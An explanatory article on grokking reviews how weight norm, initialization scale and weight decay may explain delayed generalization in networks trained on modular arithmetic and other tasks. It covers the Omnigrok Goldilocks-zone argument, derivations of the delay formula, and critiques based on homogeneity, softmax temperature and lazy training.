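# Weight Norm and Initialization Scale as an Explanation of Grokking

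## Grokking, weight norm and weight decay

Grokking occurs when a neural network begins to perform well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps that tend to lower the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the correct answers on a fixed set of training examples. Accuracy on other examples usually improves at roughly the same time. In grokking, it stays near chance for thousands of steps after the network has fitted the training examples, then climbs, sometimes to 100%.

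One explanation for the delay is that the network memorizes its training examples while its weights are too large, either because they started that way or because they grew early in training. On this account, the network generalizes only after a rule called weight decay has slowly shrunk the weights.

### Modular addition and the two accuracy curves

The usual test case is addition modulo a number p, where counting restarts from zero at p, like hours on a clock. With p = 97, the sum of 50 and 60 is 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs (a, b), each with one answer, so the whole task fits in a table. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on a random part of such tables and tested them on the remaining cells. Every number enters the network as a separate symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that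 51 comes after 50. A network can therefore reach 100% training accuracy in two different ways. It can store each answer separately, which doesn't help with the missing cells, or it can learn weights that carry out the addition, which fills in the whole table.

The best-known result of Power and colleagues is a plot of two curves, accuracy on the training cells and accuracy on the held-out cells, against the number of training steps. The operation in that plot is division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. Training accuracy comes close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy shows very little movement until about 100,000 steps and approaches perfection only near 1,000,000. The gap between the two events is the grokking delay. (Division is less remote from addition than it looks. To a network that receives only arbitrary symbols, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo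 a prime p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1, with the symbols renamed, and division corresponds to subtraction in the same way.)

The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network trains on. For a related task, composing rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues found that with 25–30% of the table available, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalize by 40–50% but hardly changed the time needed to fit the training cells. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rise nearly together, so there is little or no grokking.

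A second set-up recurs throughout the literature. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 pairs in full-batch training. The network fitted those pairs early and reached nearly 100% accuracy on the others after around 10,000 steps. Nanda and colleagues also found that the trained network turns each number into a rotation and adds two numbers by combining their rotations.

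The two set-ups differ in their use of weight decay. Nanda and colleagues used it, and saw no grokking when they trained without any such restraint on the weights. Power and colleagues produced their famous plot without weight decay, to show how late generalization can begin. They used it in most of their other runs, where it cut the amount of training data needed by more than half compared with most other changes they tried. The results need not conflict, because the main run of Nanda and colleagues lasted 40,000 steps, against a million for the famous plot, and a shorter run could easily miss a much slower route to generalization. Still, the first published example of grokking is hard to reconcile with any account that treats weight decay as indispensable.

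### The weight norm

The weight norm, written w, is the length of the list of all the weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. A network with the three weights 2, −1 and 2 has norm √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. Doubling each weight gives 4, −2 and 4, which doubles the norm to 6 but leaves the proportions among the weights, called the direction of the list, unchanged. Any setting of the weights can thus be described by its length and direction. In the weight norm explanation of grokking, the main role belongs to the length, a single number that summarizes some 400,000 weights in the transformers of Power and colleagues.

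The norm grows with both the number of weights and their size. If 400,000 weights have a typical size of 0.05, their norm is about 32, and four times as many weights of the same size have a norm of about 63. A norm can therefore be judged large or small only by comparison with others from the same architecture.

### Initialization and its scale

Training starts from random weights. Each unit in a layer multiplies its n incoming signals by weights and adds the results, so the signals grow from layer to layer if the weights are too large and shrink toward zero if they are too small. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) calculated the spread of weights that keeps signals steady in networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each layer multiplies the variance of the signals by ½ × n × (variance of the weights).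 Setting this factor to 1 gives random weights with a standard deviation of √(2/n), or 0.125 for a unit with 128 inputs. Practitioners call this He initialization or Kaiming initialization, after Kaiming He.

The "standard" initialization varies, though. By default, the neural network library PyTorch draws an ordinary layer's weights uniformly from between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. For 128 inputs, the standard deviation is about 0.051, roughly 2.4 times smaller than He's value. The naming is confusing because PyTorch gets this narrower range by calling its Kaiming routine, which is named after He, with a special setting.

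The initialization scale α is a factor that multiplies every standard starting weight. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) defines it as the weight norm after the multiplication divided by the norm before, with the PyTorch default as the standard, so α = 2 means twice the usual norm. Scaling the weights keeps their direction the same but changes the network's output. He et al. point out that a factor applied in each of L layers compounds to its L-th power, so in a three-layer ReLU network without biases, α = 2 makes the starting output eight times as large. Raising α therefore changes both the weight norm and the size of the output, and either could cause a longer delay before generalization.

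### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls every weight toward zero during training. It can be done in two ways, which are equivalent only for the simplest training method.

One is the L2 penalty: add (λ/2)w² to the loss, so that large weights cost something. Take a single weight θ, and let g be the gradient of the original loss with respect to it, that is, the rate at which the loss rises as θ rises. The penalty adds λθ to this gradient. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η then replaces θ by

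θ − η(g + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg.

The weight loses a fraction ηλ of itself and otherwise moves as it would have done anyway.

Most grokking experiments use a different method, Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. With an L2 penalty, Adam divides the term λθ in the same way, so weights with large gradients shrink less than others. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved that no choice of penalty reproduces uniform shrinkage in methods that rescale gradients unevenly like this. Their remedy, AdamW, leaves the penalty out of the gradient and shrinks all weights by the same fraction in a separate operation.

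In their own formula that fraction is λ, without the base learning rate. Common software multiplies λ by the learning rate. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, each step begins by subtracting η × λ × θ from every weight, so the fraction is ηλ, and halving the learning rate halves the decay. Power and colleagues (in most runs) and Nanda and colleagues used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, which removes 0.1% of each weight per step. If nothing else acted on the weights, the norm after t steps would be its starting value times e^(−ηλt), and it would halve in about 690 steps. With the PyTorch default of λ = 0.01 and the same learning rate, halving would take about 69,000 steps. In a real run, the gradient of the loss counteracts the decay, and the norm may level off or even rise.

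### Homogeneous networks

Several proofs about grokking concern homogeneous networks, whose output changes in a simple way when the weight norm changes. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, call a network homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by any positive number c multiplies its output by c to the power L. For example, a two-layer ReLU network with a single hidden unit outputs v × max(0, u × x), where x is the input and u and v are the weights. With u = 3, v = 2 and x = 1, the output is 6. Doubling both weights gives 24, which is 2² × 6, so the order is 2. The network is no longer homogeneous if a bias, a constant weight added to the output, is included. With a bias of 1, doubling all three weights changes the output from 7 to 26, but homogeneity of order 2 would require 28.

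Normalization layers and standard attention, the central component of a transformer, generally break homogeneity, as biases do (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026, *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*). Theorems about homogeneous networks therefore do not strictly cover the transformers in which researchers first observed grokking.

In a homogeneous classifier, the predicted class depends only on the direction of the weight vector. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor therefore changes neither the predictions nor the test accuracy. If the norm affects generalization in such a network, it must do so by influencing which direction training reaches.

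### Lazy training and feature learning

A network can fit its training data in two regimes. In the lazy regime, also called the kernel regime, the weights move so little that the network behaves throughout training like a linear model on the features set by its random initial weights. In the rich regime, also called the feature learning regime, the weights move far enough to change the features, which can then adapt to the task.

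Large starting weights favour lazy training, as the small network above shows. With x = 1 and u and v both starting at 1, if fitting the data requires the output to rise by 1, both weights must grow by about 41%. If they start at 10, they need to grow by only 0.5%, because each weight's effect on the output is proportional to the other weight. That effect also changes by only 0.5% during training, so a linear approximation made at the start remains accurate.

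*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) established the general result for homogeneous networks whose starting output does not grow with the weights. A network with many hidden units can meet this condition because contributions of opposite sign can cancel. Otherwise, training must first undo a large error, and the weights must travel further. In the paper's experiments with two-layer ReLU networks, larger starting weights still allowed a nearly perfect fit to the training data but gave worse results on new data.

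Large weights are only one way to put a network in the lazy regime. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) also list very wide layers and a large constant multiplying the output, neither of which requires changing the size of the individual weights.

### The claim in three parts

Liu and colleagues combined these ideas into an explanation of grokking, which remains disputed. Kumar and colleagues report networks that grok without weight decay while their norm increases. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) proves that a simple model can generalize late without weight decay. But *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) concludes from experiments on modular arithmetic that the norm controls the delay. The dispute is hard to settle partly because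 the explanation makes three claims, any of which could hold without the others.

1. A favourable norm exists. Liu and colleagues hold that generalizing solutions lie around a shell in the space of weights, at a radius w_c often called the Goldilocks zone, and that networks fitted at norms well above or below it do worse on test data. (Plotted against the norm, training loss then looks like an L and test loss like a U.)

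2. Large starting weights lead to memorization above that norm. A network that begins outside the shell reaches a nearby solution that fits only the training data, and there the gradient of the loss almost vanishes. On modular addition the network can start at an ordinary norm and climb past w_c while it memorizes. Kumar and colleagues accept the link between large starting weights and grokking but attribute it to lazy training.

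3. Slow shrinkage toward the favourable norm sets the delay. If decay alone carries the weights inward, the delay should be proportional to 1/(ηλ), so that halving the decay doubles the wait. A delay of that form is weaker evidence than it seems: Pracher and colleagues derive the same proportionality from the gradual growth of useful features, and cite work that finds it in linear models, whose features never change.

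## The argument from a favourable weight norm

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues attribute the grokking delay to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss vary with the weight norm. At each fixed norm, they search all directions of the weight vector for the lowest training loss, then record the training and test losses of the resulting network. These are called the reduced training loss and the reduced test loss. Plotted against the norm, the reduced training loss is typically L-shaped and the reduced test loss U-shaped. On this account, grokking occurs at norms where the training curve is already flat but the test curve is still high.

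### The L and the U

The reduced losses can be calculated exactly for a model with two weights. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, trained such a model, which multiplies two input numbers by weights u and v and adds the results. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, and it is tested on adding other pairs of numbers. Any weights with u + v = 2 fit the example, but only u = v = 1 performs addition. With squared error as the loss and test numbers from a standard normal distribution, the reduced losses are as follows.

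| Weight norm | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 |

If the norm is below √2, the weights are too small to produce an output of 2. At a norm of √2, only one point fits the example, and it gets other sums right too. At any larger norm, two points fit the example, but both get other sums wrong. At norm 2, for example, these points are (0, 2) and (2, 0), which each ignore one number and double the other. The favourable norm w_c is therefore √2.

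Liu and colleagues propose the same picture for networks with hundreds of thousands of weights, in which many solutions above w_c fit the training data but few generalize, and no solution below w_c fits well. They explain the flat part of the L by noting that extra norm can always go into weights that have no effect on the output, so a larger norm never forces a worse fit. They support the right arm of the U with measured curves but give no comparable argument for it.

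### The delay from decay alone

Once a network that started outside the shell has fitted its data, the gradient almost vanishes, leaving weight decay as nearly the only force on the weights. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, showed that weight decay in AdamW makes the weights a moving average of past updates, with a timescale of about 1/(ηλ) steps. The contribution of updates made during memorization therefore fades on that timescale.

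If the gradient is exactly zero, a network with norm w₀ has, after t more steps, the norm

w(t) = w₀(1 − ηλ)^t ≈ w₀ e^(−ηλt).

Setting w(t) equal to w_c and taking logarithms gives the delay:

t = ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηλ).

Liu and colleagues write this without η, because they absorb the learning rate into the unit of time. Counting in steps brings it back. With η = 0.001, the formula gives these delays:

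| λ | Steps if w₀ = 2w_c | Steps if w₀ = 4w_c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 693 | 1,386 |
| 0.1 | 6,931 | 13,863 |
| 0.03 | 23,105 | 46,210 |

Weight decay removes a fixed fraction of the norm at each step, so at λ = 1 doubling the starting norm a second time adds only another 693 steps. Large starting weights alone therefore cannot produce a very long delay, whereas dividing λ by ten makes the delay ten times longer.

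Pure shrinkage is hard to reconcile with the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which took about 10,000 steps to generalize with learning rate η = 0.001 and weight decay λ = 1. Over that many steps, pure shrinkage would divide the weight norm by e^10, or about 22,000, and no network could shrink that much and still fit its data.

The formula does better with more training data. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, trained a similar transformer on half the table for p = 97, with the same η and λ. Its norm was about 62 when it had memorized the data and about 17 after it had generalized. The formula turns these norms into roughly 1,280 steps, and the average delay over ten runs was 1,000. Even here the norm did not shrink freely. The squared norm contracted at a fitted 0.14% per step, where decay alone would remove 0.2%. (The paper compares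 the 0.14% with 0.1%, which is the rate for the norm itself, and concludes that AdamW speeds up the contraction.)

Musat's two-weight model shows how the gradient interferes with weight decay. After the model fits its example, its weights are near (0, 2), and decay pulls both toward zero. Reducing their sum would worsen the fit, so the gradient cancels that part of the pull and leaves only the part along the line u + v = 2. On this line, the weights can be written as (1 − d, 1 + d), where d measures how far the model is from correct addition. When λ is small, d shrinks by the fraction ηλ at each step, while the norm, √(2 + 2d²), levels off at √2.

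The formula predicts that the norm reaches √2 after 0.35/(ηλ) steps. By then the test loss has only halved, and it falls to 1% of its starting value only after 2.3/(ηλ) steps. The delay is still proportional to 1/(ηλ) and still grows with the logarithm of the starting distance. But it is the error in the solution that shrinks exponentially, and the norm falls only as a result.

A wait proportional to 1/(ηλ) also occurs outside grokking. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L₂ regularization*, found that the number of steps to the best test accuracy in ordinary image classification scaled as 1/(ηλ) over six orders of magnitude in ηλ.

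### No decay, too much decay and small starting weights

With λ = 0, the formula gives an infinite wait, so the network stays at the solution it memorized. Liu and colleagues allow an exception for implicit regularization, meaning any other tendency of training to reduce the norm. This exception can accommodate Power and colleagues' run without weight decay, but it also makes the prediction harder to refute. Power and colleagues found that decay toward the network's starting weights also helped it generalize, though less than decay toward zero, and concluded that a preference for weights near zero explains only part of weight decay's benefit.

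The network generalizes earlier as the weight decay λ increases, up to a limit. Too much decay drives the weights to zero before the network has fitted anything. Truong, Truong and colleagues found that with plain stochastic gradient descent at η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the norm collapsed and the network never memorized the training data, although it grokked when trained with AdamW at the same two values.

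A network that starts inside the shell should not grok. It can't fit the data at its current norm, so minimizing the training loss increases the norm, and the network reaches w_c while it is still learning the training examples. Test accuracy then rises along with training accuracy, whatever the weight decay, unless the weights are so small that the network barely trains. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports this growth in norm in networks that solve physical equations. Networks with small starting weights grew to a norm of about 10, which is the lower end of the range where one of the two training methods had worked best with the norm held fixed.

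Musat's model behaves in the same way. Fitting its training example changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its initial value. Before weight decay has any effect, training moves weights of (−0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 1.1), where the test loss is 0.02. Musat's own starting point, (−1, 1), moves to (0, 2), where the test loss is 2. Tripling that starting point to (−3, 3) leads to (−2, 4) and a test loss of 18.

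### Why arithmetic groks at ordinary starting weights

Liu and colleagues suggest that most networks do not grok because standard initialization puts them at or below w_c. But transformers that learn modular arithmetic do grok, even though they also start at a standard scale. The proposed explanation is that w_c depends on how the network represents its inputs.

Each number enters the network as an embedding, a list of trainable values that are random at first. The remaining weights form a decoder, which turns embeddings into an answer. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) studied a small model of ordinary addition that sums the two embeddings and passes the result to the decoder. If the embeddings are evenly spaced on a line, 5 + 9 gives the decoder the same input as 6 + 8, so a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 also gets 5 + 9 right without having seen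 it. With random embeddings, each pair produces a different input, and the decoder has to memorize each answer separately.

The numbers 0 to 9 have 19 possible sums but 55 pairs, ignoring order. The numbers 0 to 96 have 193 sums and 4,753 pairs. A network with random embeddings has to distinguish all the pairs, while one with orderly embeddings only has to distinguish the sums. Distinguishing more cases takes a more complex function and, Liu and colleagues argue, larger weights, so w_c is higher for a poor representation than for a good one. A starting norm that suits random embeddings is therefore too large for orderly ones.

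Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, also hold that memorizing requires more norm, but their explanation does not assume a favourable radius. They compare how much norm a memorizing mechanism and a generalizing mechanism in the network each need to produce outputs of a given size. The memorizing mechanism needs more norm with every added example, while the generalizing mechanism needs the same amount. Above a critical amount of data, weight decay therefore favours the generalizing mechanism, which needs less norm but is slower to learn. Evidence that memorization needs large weights supports both theories, so it cannot by itself establish that a U exists.

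### A model with two variables

Liu and colleagues model the role of representation with two variables, the norm w of the decoder and the "representation messiness" m. The embeddings are a mixture of a random arrangement, with weight m, and an evenly spaced one, which is ideal, with weight 1 − m. For each pair (w, m), Liu and colleagues trained only the direction of the decoder's weights and recorded the losses. The test loss depended strongly on m and the training loss only weakly. The training loss was high and steep at small norms and low and almost flat at large norms, with a sloping boundary between the two regions.

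In the model, both quantities move downhill on the reduced training loss ℓ, and decay also acts on w. With the same learning rate for both,

dw/dt = −η(∂ℓ/∂w + λw) and dm/dt = −η ∂ℓ/∂m.

A typical run goes through points that the paper labels A to E:

- **A to C.** The network starts at A, in the steep region. It rolls down the training loss to B, and momentum can carry it on to C, in the flat region. It now fits the training data, but its representation is still messy.
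- **C to D.** Only decay acts. The logarithm of w falls at the constant speed ηλ, and m stands still.
- **D to E.** Near the boundary the training loss starts to rise again, and its gradient pushes toward larger w and smaller m. This push cancels the part of the decay that points across the boundary. The part along the boundary remains, so the network slides down it, growing tidier as its norm falls, until it reaches the generalizing solution at E.

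The delay is the time from C to E. Plot log w horizontally and m vertically. Let L be the horizontal distance from C to E, h the drop in m, and θ the angle between the boundary and the horizontal axis. The slide from D to E has length h/sin θ and speed ηλ cos θ. It covers h/tan θ of the horizontal distance, which leaves L − h/tan θ for the stretch from C to D at speed ηλ. Adding the two times gives

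t = [L − h/tan θ + h/(sin θ cos θ)]/(ηλ) = (L + h tan θ)/(ηλ),

because 1/(sin θ cos θ) − 1/tan θ = tan θ. If h = 0, the representation has nothing to improve, L equals ln(w₀/w_c), and the earlier formula returns.

The added term can be large. With L = 1.5 (a 4.5-fold fall in norm), h = 1 and ηλ = 0.001, pure shrinkage would take 1,500 steps. A boundary at 45° raises this to 2,500, and one at 80° to about 7,170. On a steep boundary, a tidy representation needs only slightly less norm than a messy one, so weight decay points almost directly into the boundary and has only a small component along it. With the added term, a delay of 10,000 steps at λ = 1 no longer requires an implausibly large fall in norm.

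The slope also explains the effect of training data. In the computed landscapes, the boundary was flatter with 55 training examples than with 45, which means a smaller tan θ and a shorter wait. With 35 or 25 examples, the boundary did not connect to the generalizing solution, so no amount of training would reach that solution. The tilt makes sense if a messy representation has to store each example separately, since it then needs a larger norm to store more examples. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues had found a threshold by a different method, calculating that the training examples usually fail to determine an evenly spaced arrangement when they cover less than about 40% of the pairs.

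The formula correctly shows that a steeper boundary means a longer wait, but it is less reliable for predicting step counts. Its derivation assumes that the loss pushes at right angles to the boundary on a plot with a logarithmic axis, which follows from the two equations of motion only when w is close to 1. Otherwise, h tan θ must be divided by roughly w², which can make it much smaller.

### What the argument takes for granted

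The reasoning rests on three assumptions that Liu and colleagues do not prove. The first is that the U exists. They describe it as common in experiments, not as a universal law, and for the shell they cite *The Goldilocks zone* (Fort and Scherlis, 2018). That paper uses the name for a range of norms in which the loss curves upward in most directions. Standard initialization falls inside this range, and networks confined to random low-dimensional slices of weight space reached higher accuracy when the slice passed through it. These results are evidence about good places to start training. Because so few directions were free to change, low accuracy outside the zone could come from trouble fitting the data as easily as from a failure to generalize. In the work on physical equations, one of the two training methods did about equally well at every norm tested from 10 upward, which is another reason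 for caution about the U. In homogeneous classifiers, a U can arise only from the directions that the search finds at each norm.

The second assumption is that the bottom of the U is narrow. If a wide range of norms generalizes, a network can start with large weights and already be within that range. Liu and colleagues found that the range was wider with more training data, and wider with the cross-entropy loss usual in classification than with squared error. The value of w_c is also not fixed by the task. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong and colleagues recorded a norm of about 49 at the moment of generalization with λ = 3 and about 63 with λ = 0.3. The target norm in the delay formula therefore changes with the weight decay, whose effect the formula is meant to predict.

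Finally, the argument requires a network that reaches w_c to find the generalizing solution there, although weight vectors of that norm can point in any direction. Musat's model starts at (−1, 1), whose norm is √2, and there it subtracts instead of adding. The two-variable model assumes this difficulty away. Its decoder always has the best direction for the current w and m, and its embeddings can move only along the straight path from random to ideal. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, call the original explanation informal and prove a version of its slow phase, in which weak weight decay lowers the norm along the set of fitted solutions over a time of order 1/λ. They add that this result alone does not imply any improvement on test data.

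## Loss measured at a fixed weight norm

The evidence for a U-shaped test curve comes from networks trained at a constant weight norm. Liu and colleagues start each network from standard random weights multiplied by α, and after every optimizer step they rescale all the weights to restore the starting norm. If the starting norm is 30 and a step raises it to 30.3, they multiply every weight by 30/30.3, or about 0.99. The final training and test losses each give one point on a curve of loss against weight norm. They repeat the run for many values of α to trace both curves, and do this for training sets of different sizes.

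The reduced loss is defined as the loss of the network with the lowest training loss among all networks with a given weight norm. The procedure finds only the network where one training run stops. Liu and colleagues treat that network as the minimum, but concede in a footnote that this is generally untrue when the loss landscape is not convex, as is normally the case for neural networks. Truong and colleagues later also held the norm fixed, but to measure how the delay before generalization depends on it.

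### Curves from five tasks

In the simplest task, a "student" network learns to reproduce the labels that a "teacher" network with random weights assigns to random inputs. Both networks have two hidden layers of 100 tanh units, with outputs between −1 and 1. With 100 training examples, the student's training loss falls as α increases to about 1 and stays near zero above that. Its test loss is lowest near α = 1 and rises on both sides. The position of this minimum is less informative than it looks, because the teacher also has α = 1, so its own weights are a perfect solution at almost exactly that norm.

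Liu and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network on MNIST images of handwritten digits, using squared error as the loss, and plotted error rates. Training and test error are both low at the standard norm. At larger norms the training error stays low while the test error rises, which is the mismatch the explanation relies on. At a given enlarged norm, more training images lower the test error. On a chart of norm against training set size, the lines of equal test error are shaped like a thumb, and the tip marks the training set size below which no norm gives that error. The L shape of the training curve and the U shape of the test curve are clearer with 200 images than with 8,000.

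The results for text and molecules depend on the amount of data in the same way. A network that reads IMDb film reviews word by word and classifies them as positive or negative showed a mismatch with 1,000 reviews. A network that predicts a property of small molecules from the QM9 database also showed a mismatch when the training set was small, and its two curves separated somewhere above α = 1.

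The fifth task matters most, because grokking first appeared in transformers on modular arithmetic. Liu and colleagues used Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer for addition modulo 113, and varied both the weight norm and the share of the addition table used for training. The training loss keeps its L shape and the test loss its U shape for α between 0.1 and 4. If less than about 25% of the table is used for training, the network does not generalize at any norm, which agrees with the thresholds in earlier work on grokking.

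Liu and colleagues also used reduced losses to explain why MNIST does not grok at ordinary starting weights. They blended each image with a uniform grey square whose brightness encodes the label, so an image of a 2 turns into a grid filled with the number 2. This is the MNIST counterpart of mixing random with evenly spaced embeddings. With all 60,000 training images, the training and test losses behaved alike and hardly depended on the blend. Raw images are already a good representation, so a network can reach decent test accuracy without first finding a better one, whereas in modular addition a poor representation leaves test accuracy at chance.

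### Training loss that rises at large norms

The training curve is not always L-shaped. With the full set of IMDb reviews, training error rises along with test error at large norms, making both curves U-shaped. The same happens on QM9 with a large training set, and the transformer's training loss rises once α exceeds 4. The explanation predicts grokking only when there is a range of norms where the test curve is high and the training curve is low, so Liu and colleagues conclude that it predicts no grokking on the two large datasets.

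*Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* trained networks to solve physical equations for 5,000 passes at each of ten fixed weight norms. With one of the two loss functions, final training loss was lowest at norms between 10 and 30 and rose steadily above that range. These norms favour fitting the equation, but the experiment had no separate test loss.

In principle, a reduced training loss should never rise with the norm, since a network can leave extra norm unused. Liu and colleagues plausibly suspect trouble with optimization at very large weights. If so, the run has missed the lowest training loss on the sphere, and the recorded test loss comes from a different network than the one the definition requires. The high test error on the full IMDb set at large norms may be the error of a network that has failed to learn the reviews.

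### The origin of the Goldilocks zone

Fort and Scherlis mainly found a property of networks before training, although Liu and colleagues credit them with finding a shell in weight space where generalization is better than outside it. Fort and Scherlis scaled random starting weights to different radii and measured the curvature of the loss at each radius, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

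At any point the loss has a set of principal curvatures, positive where it bends upward and negative where it bends downward. Fort and Scherlis divided the sum of these curvatures by the square root of the sum of their squares. If 60 of 100 principal curvatures equal 1 and the other 40 equal −1, the sum is 20 and the root is 10, so the ratio is 2. Although only 60% of these curvatures are positive, the loss bends upward along about 92% of random directions, because the curvature along a random direction is a weighted average of all 100. At the standard starting radius, the measured ratio was about 6, so nearly every random direction bent upward. The ratio was much lower at radii well below or above the standard one, and Fort and Scherlis called the shell in between the Goldilocks zone.

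Most of this curvature comes from the loss growing with the radius. An untrained ReLU classifier with small weights gives ten classes nearly equal probabilities, so its loss stays at about ln 10, or 2.3, however small the weights are. Past a certain radius, its random predictions become confident, and the loss grows as the radius raised to the number of layers. A straight line that touches a sphere at one point moves away from the center in both directions. If the loss grows with the radius, it therefore rises both ways along the line, and the point of contact looks like a minimum. This explanation doesn't depend on training the network or on its performance on new data.

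Fort and Scherlis also trained networks, but mostly along a small number of random directions. When they kept such a network on a sphere, its validation accuracy (accuracy on examples outside the training set) was good only near the standard radius and fell off on both sides. When they let it move on a flat plane, starting closer to the origin did no harm, because the plane extended outward into the zone. The result on spheres resembles a U and is probably the source of the later claim about generalization. However, the networks outside the zone may have failed to fit even their training data.

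Fort and Scherlis also found that starting points with more upward curvature had lower validation loss at initialization, and there were hints that full training on MNIST from such points was faster. Curvature did not correlate with accuracy, however, and they concluded that it indicates a good place to start optimizing more than a good place to finish. They hypothesized that the zone might also be rich in good final solutions, since ordinary training from small weights moved outward to it.

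In work on grokking, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues used "Goldilocks zone" in yet another sense, for a region of training settings, such as learning rates, in which networks learn useful representations.

### Softmax temperature in place of the norm

Even if the Goldilocks zone is defined only by curvature, the weight norm alone does not determine whether a network is in it. A classifier turns its outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each output and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Many versions first divide the outputs by a temperature T, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe, 2024) showed that the temperature can undo the effect of a change in norm.

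Multiplying the weights of a homogeneous network of order L by α multiplies its outputs by α^L, so setting the softmax temperature T to α^L restores the original probabilities. Every curvature of the loss is then divided by α², which leaves the ratio used by Fort and Scherlis unchanged. Any starting norm can therefore lie in the Goldilocks zone. Vysogorets and colleagues also reproduced the rise and fall of the ratio at ordinary starting weights by varying T alone.

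The equivalence extends to training by plain gradient descent. For a three-layer network with doubled weights, a temperature of T = 8 restores the original probabilities, and a learning rate four times as large keeps each step the same size relative to the weights. The larger network then makes the same predictions as the original at every step of training, on both training and test examples. With weight decay, this still holds if both networks lose the same fraction of their weights per step. Whether a norm is too large therefore depends on the temperature and learning rate.

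Vysogorets and colleagues also found that the zone is a poor predictor of successful training. For LeNet-5, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, the zone stretched from α = 1 to α = 18, yet the network did no better than chance for any α above 1.8, whatever the learning rate. A different network, trained on images of clothing, started with weights far above the standard scale and fitted its training data perfectly, but its accuracy on test images was 75%, ten points lower than when it started with standard weights. The second result fits the weight norm explanation, but Vysogorets and colleagues attribute it to lazy training.

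### Shrinking the weights without turning them

The homogeneity of common networks also raises a problem for the U itself. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) object in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that neither Fort and Scherlis nor Liu and colleagues explain why a narrow zone of good generalization should exist. In a homogeneous network, the predicted class depends only on the direction of the weights, so every classifier available at one norm is available at every other, and a larger norm adds no power to memorize. Hu, one of the co-authors, also asks in the lecture slides *Toward Demystifying Grokking* what determines the zone's radius and why the zone is narrow.

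Shrinking the weights therefore cannot by itself produce grokking in a homogeneous classifier; their direction must also change. In the delay formula ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηλ), weight decay alone reduces the weight norm from w₀ to w_c, which would not change such a classifier's test accuracy. Uniform decay only rescales the weights, so it can change their direction only indirectly, by shrinking the outputs until the training loss rises and the gradient becomes strong enough to turn the weights. In the simplified setting that Lyu and colleagues analyse, the norm falls exponentially for a long time while the direction hardly changes.

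The objection does not apply to every one of the five tasks. Networks with tanh units, the text-reading network and the transformer are not homogeneous, so the norm can affect which functions they can represent. A tanh network with very small weights, for example, is almost linear. The digit classifier is closer to homogeneous. Standard ReLU layers include biases, which break homogeneity, but Vysogorets and colleagues point out that biases become negligible next to the other signals when all the weights are large. The objection is therefore strongest at large norms, on the right arm of the U.

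It also matters whether a curve shows loss or error. With cross-entropy, the loss on a confident wrong answer is roughly the gap between the output for the chosen class and the output for the correct one. Doubling the weights of a three-layer homogeneous network makes that gap eight times as large, so test loss can rise steeply with the norm while every prediction stays the same. The MNIST curves show error rates, so this effect cannot explain why they rise at large norms. The weights of those networks point in worse directions.

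### Many perfect fits at one norm

Many networks have good weight directions even at large norms. In the discussion under *Paper summary omnigrok grokking beyond algorithmic data*, a LessWrong post, one commenter noted that a ReLU network computes the same function if one layer's weights are multiplied by a positive factor and the next layer's are divided by it. For example, a single unit with incoming weight u = 3 and outgoing weight v = 2 turns a positive input x into 6x, and its weight norm is √13, or about 3.6. With u = 6 and v = 1, it still gives 6x, but the norm is about 6.1. Some choice of u and v gives the same function at every norm from √12 upward.

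A ReLU network that generalizes at w_c therefore has copies at all larger norms, with identical outputs on every training and test example. If the procedure for measuring reduced loss started from a copy that fits its training data perfectly, the gradient would be zero and the measured test loss would be the copy's own, which is low. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports generalizing solutions at large norms in practice, in networks that grokked modular addition and subtraction without weight decay while their norm rose throughout.

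Another participant in the LessWrong discussion replied that these copies don't undermine the argument, because it only requires that training at different norms leads to different networks. This fairly describes what Liu and colleagues measured, but it means that the right arm of the U shows where training ends up rather than where generalizing solutions lie.

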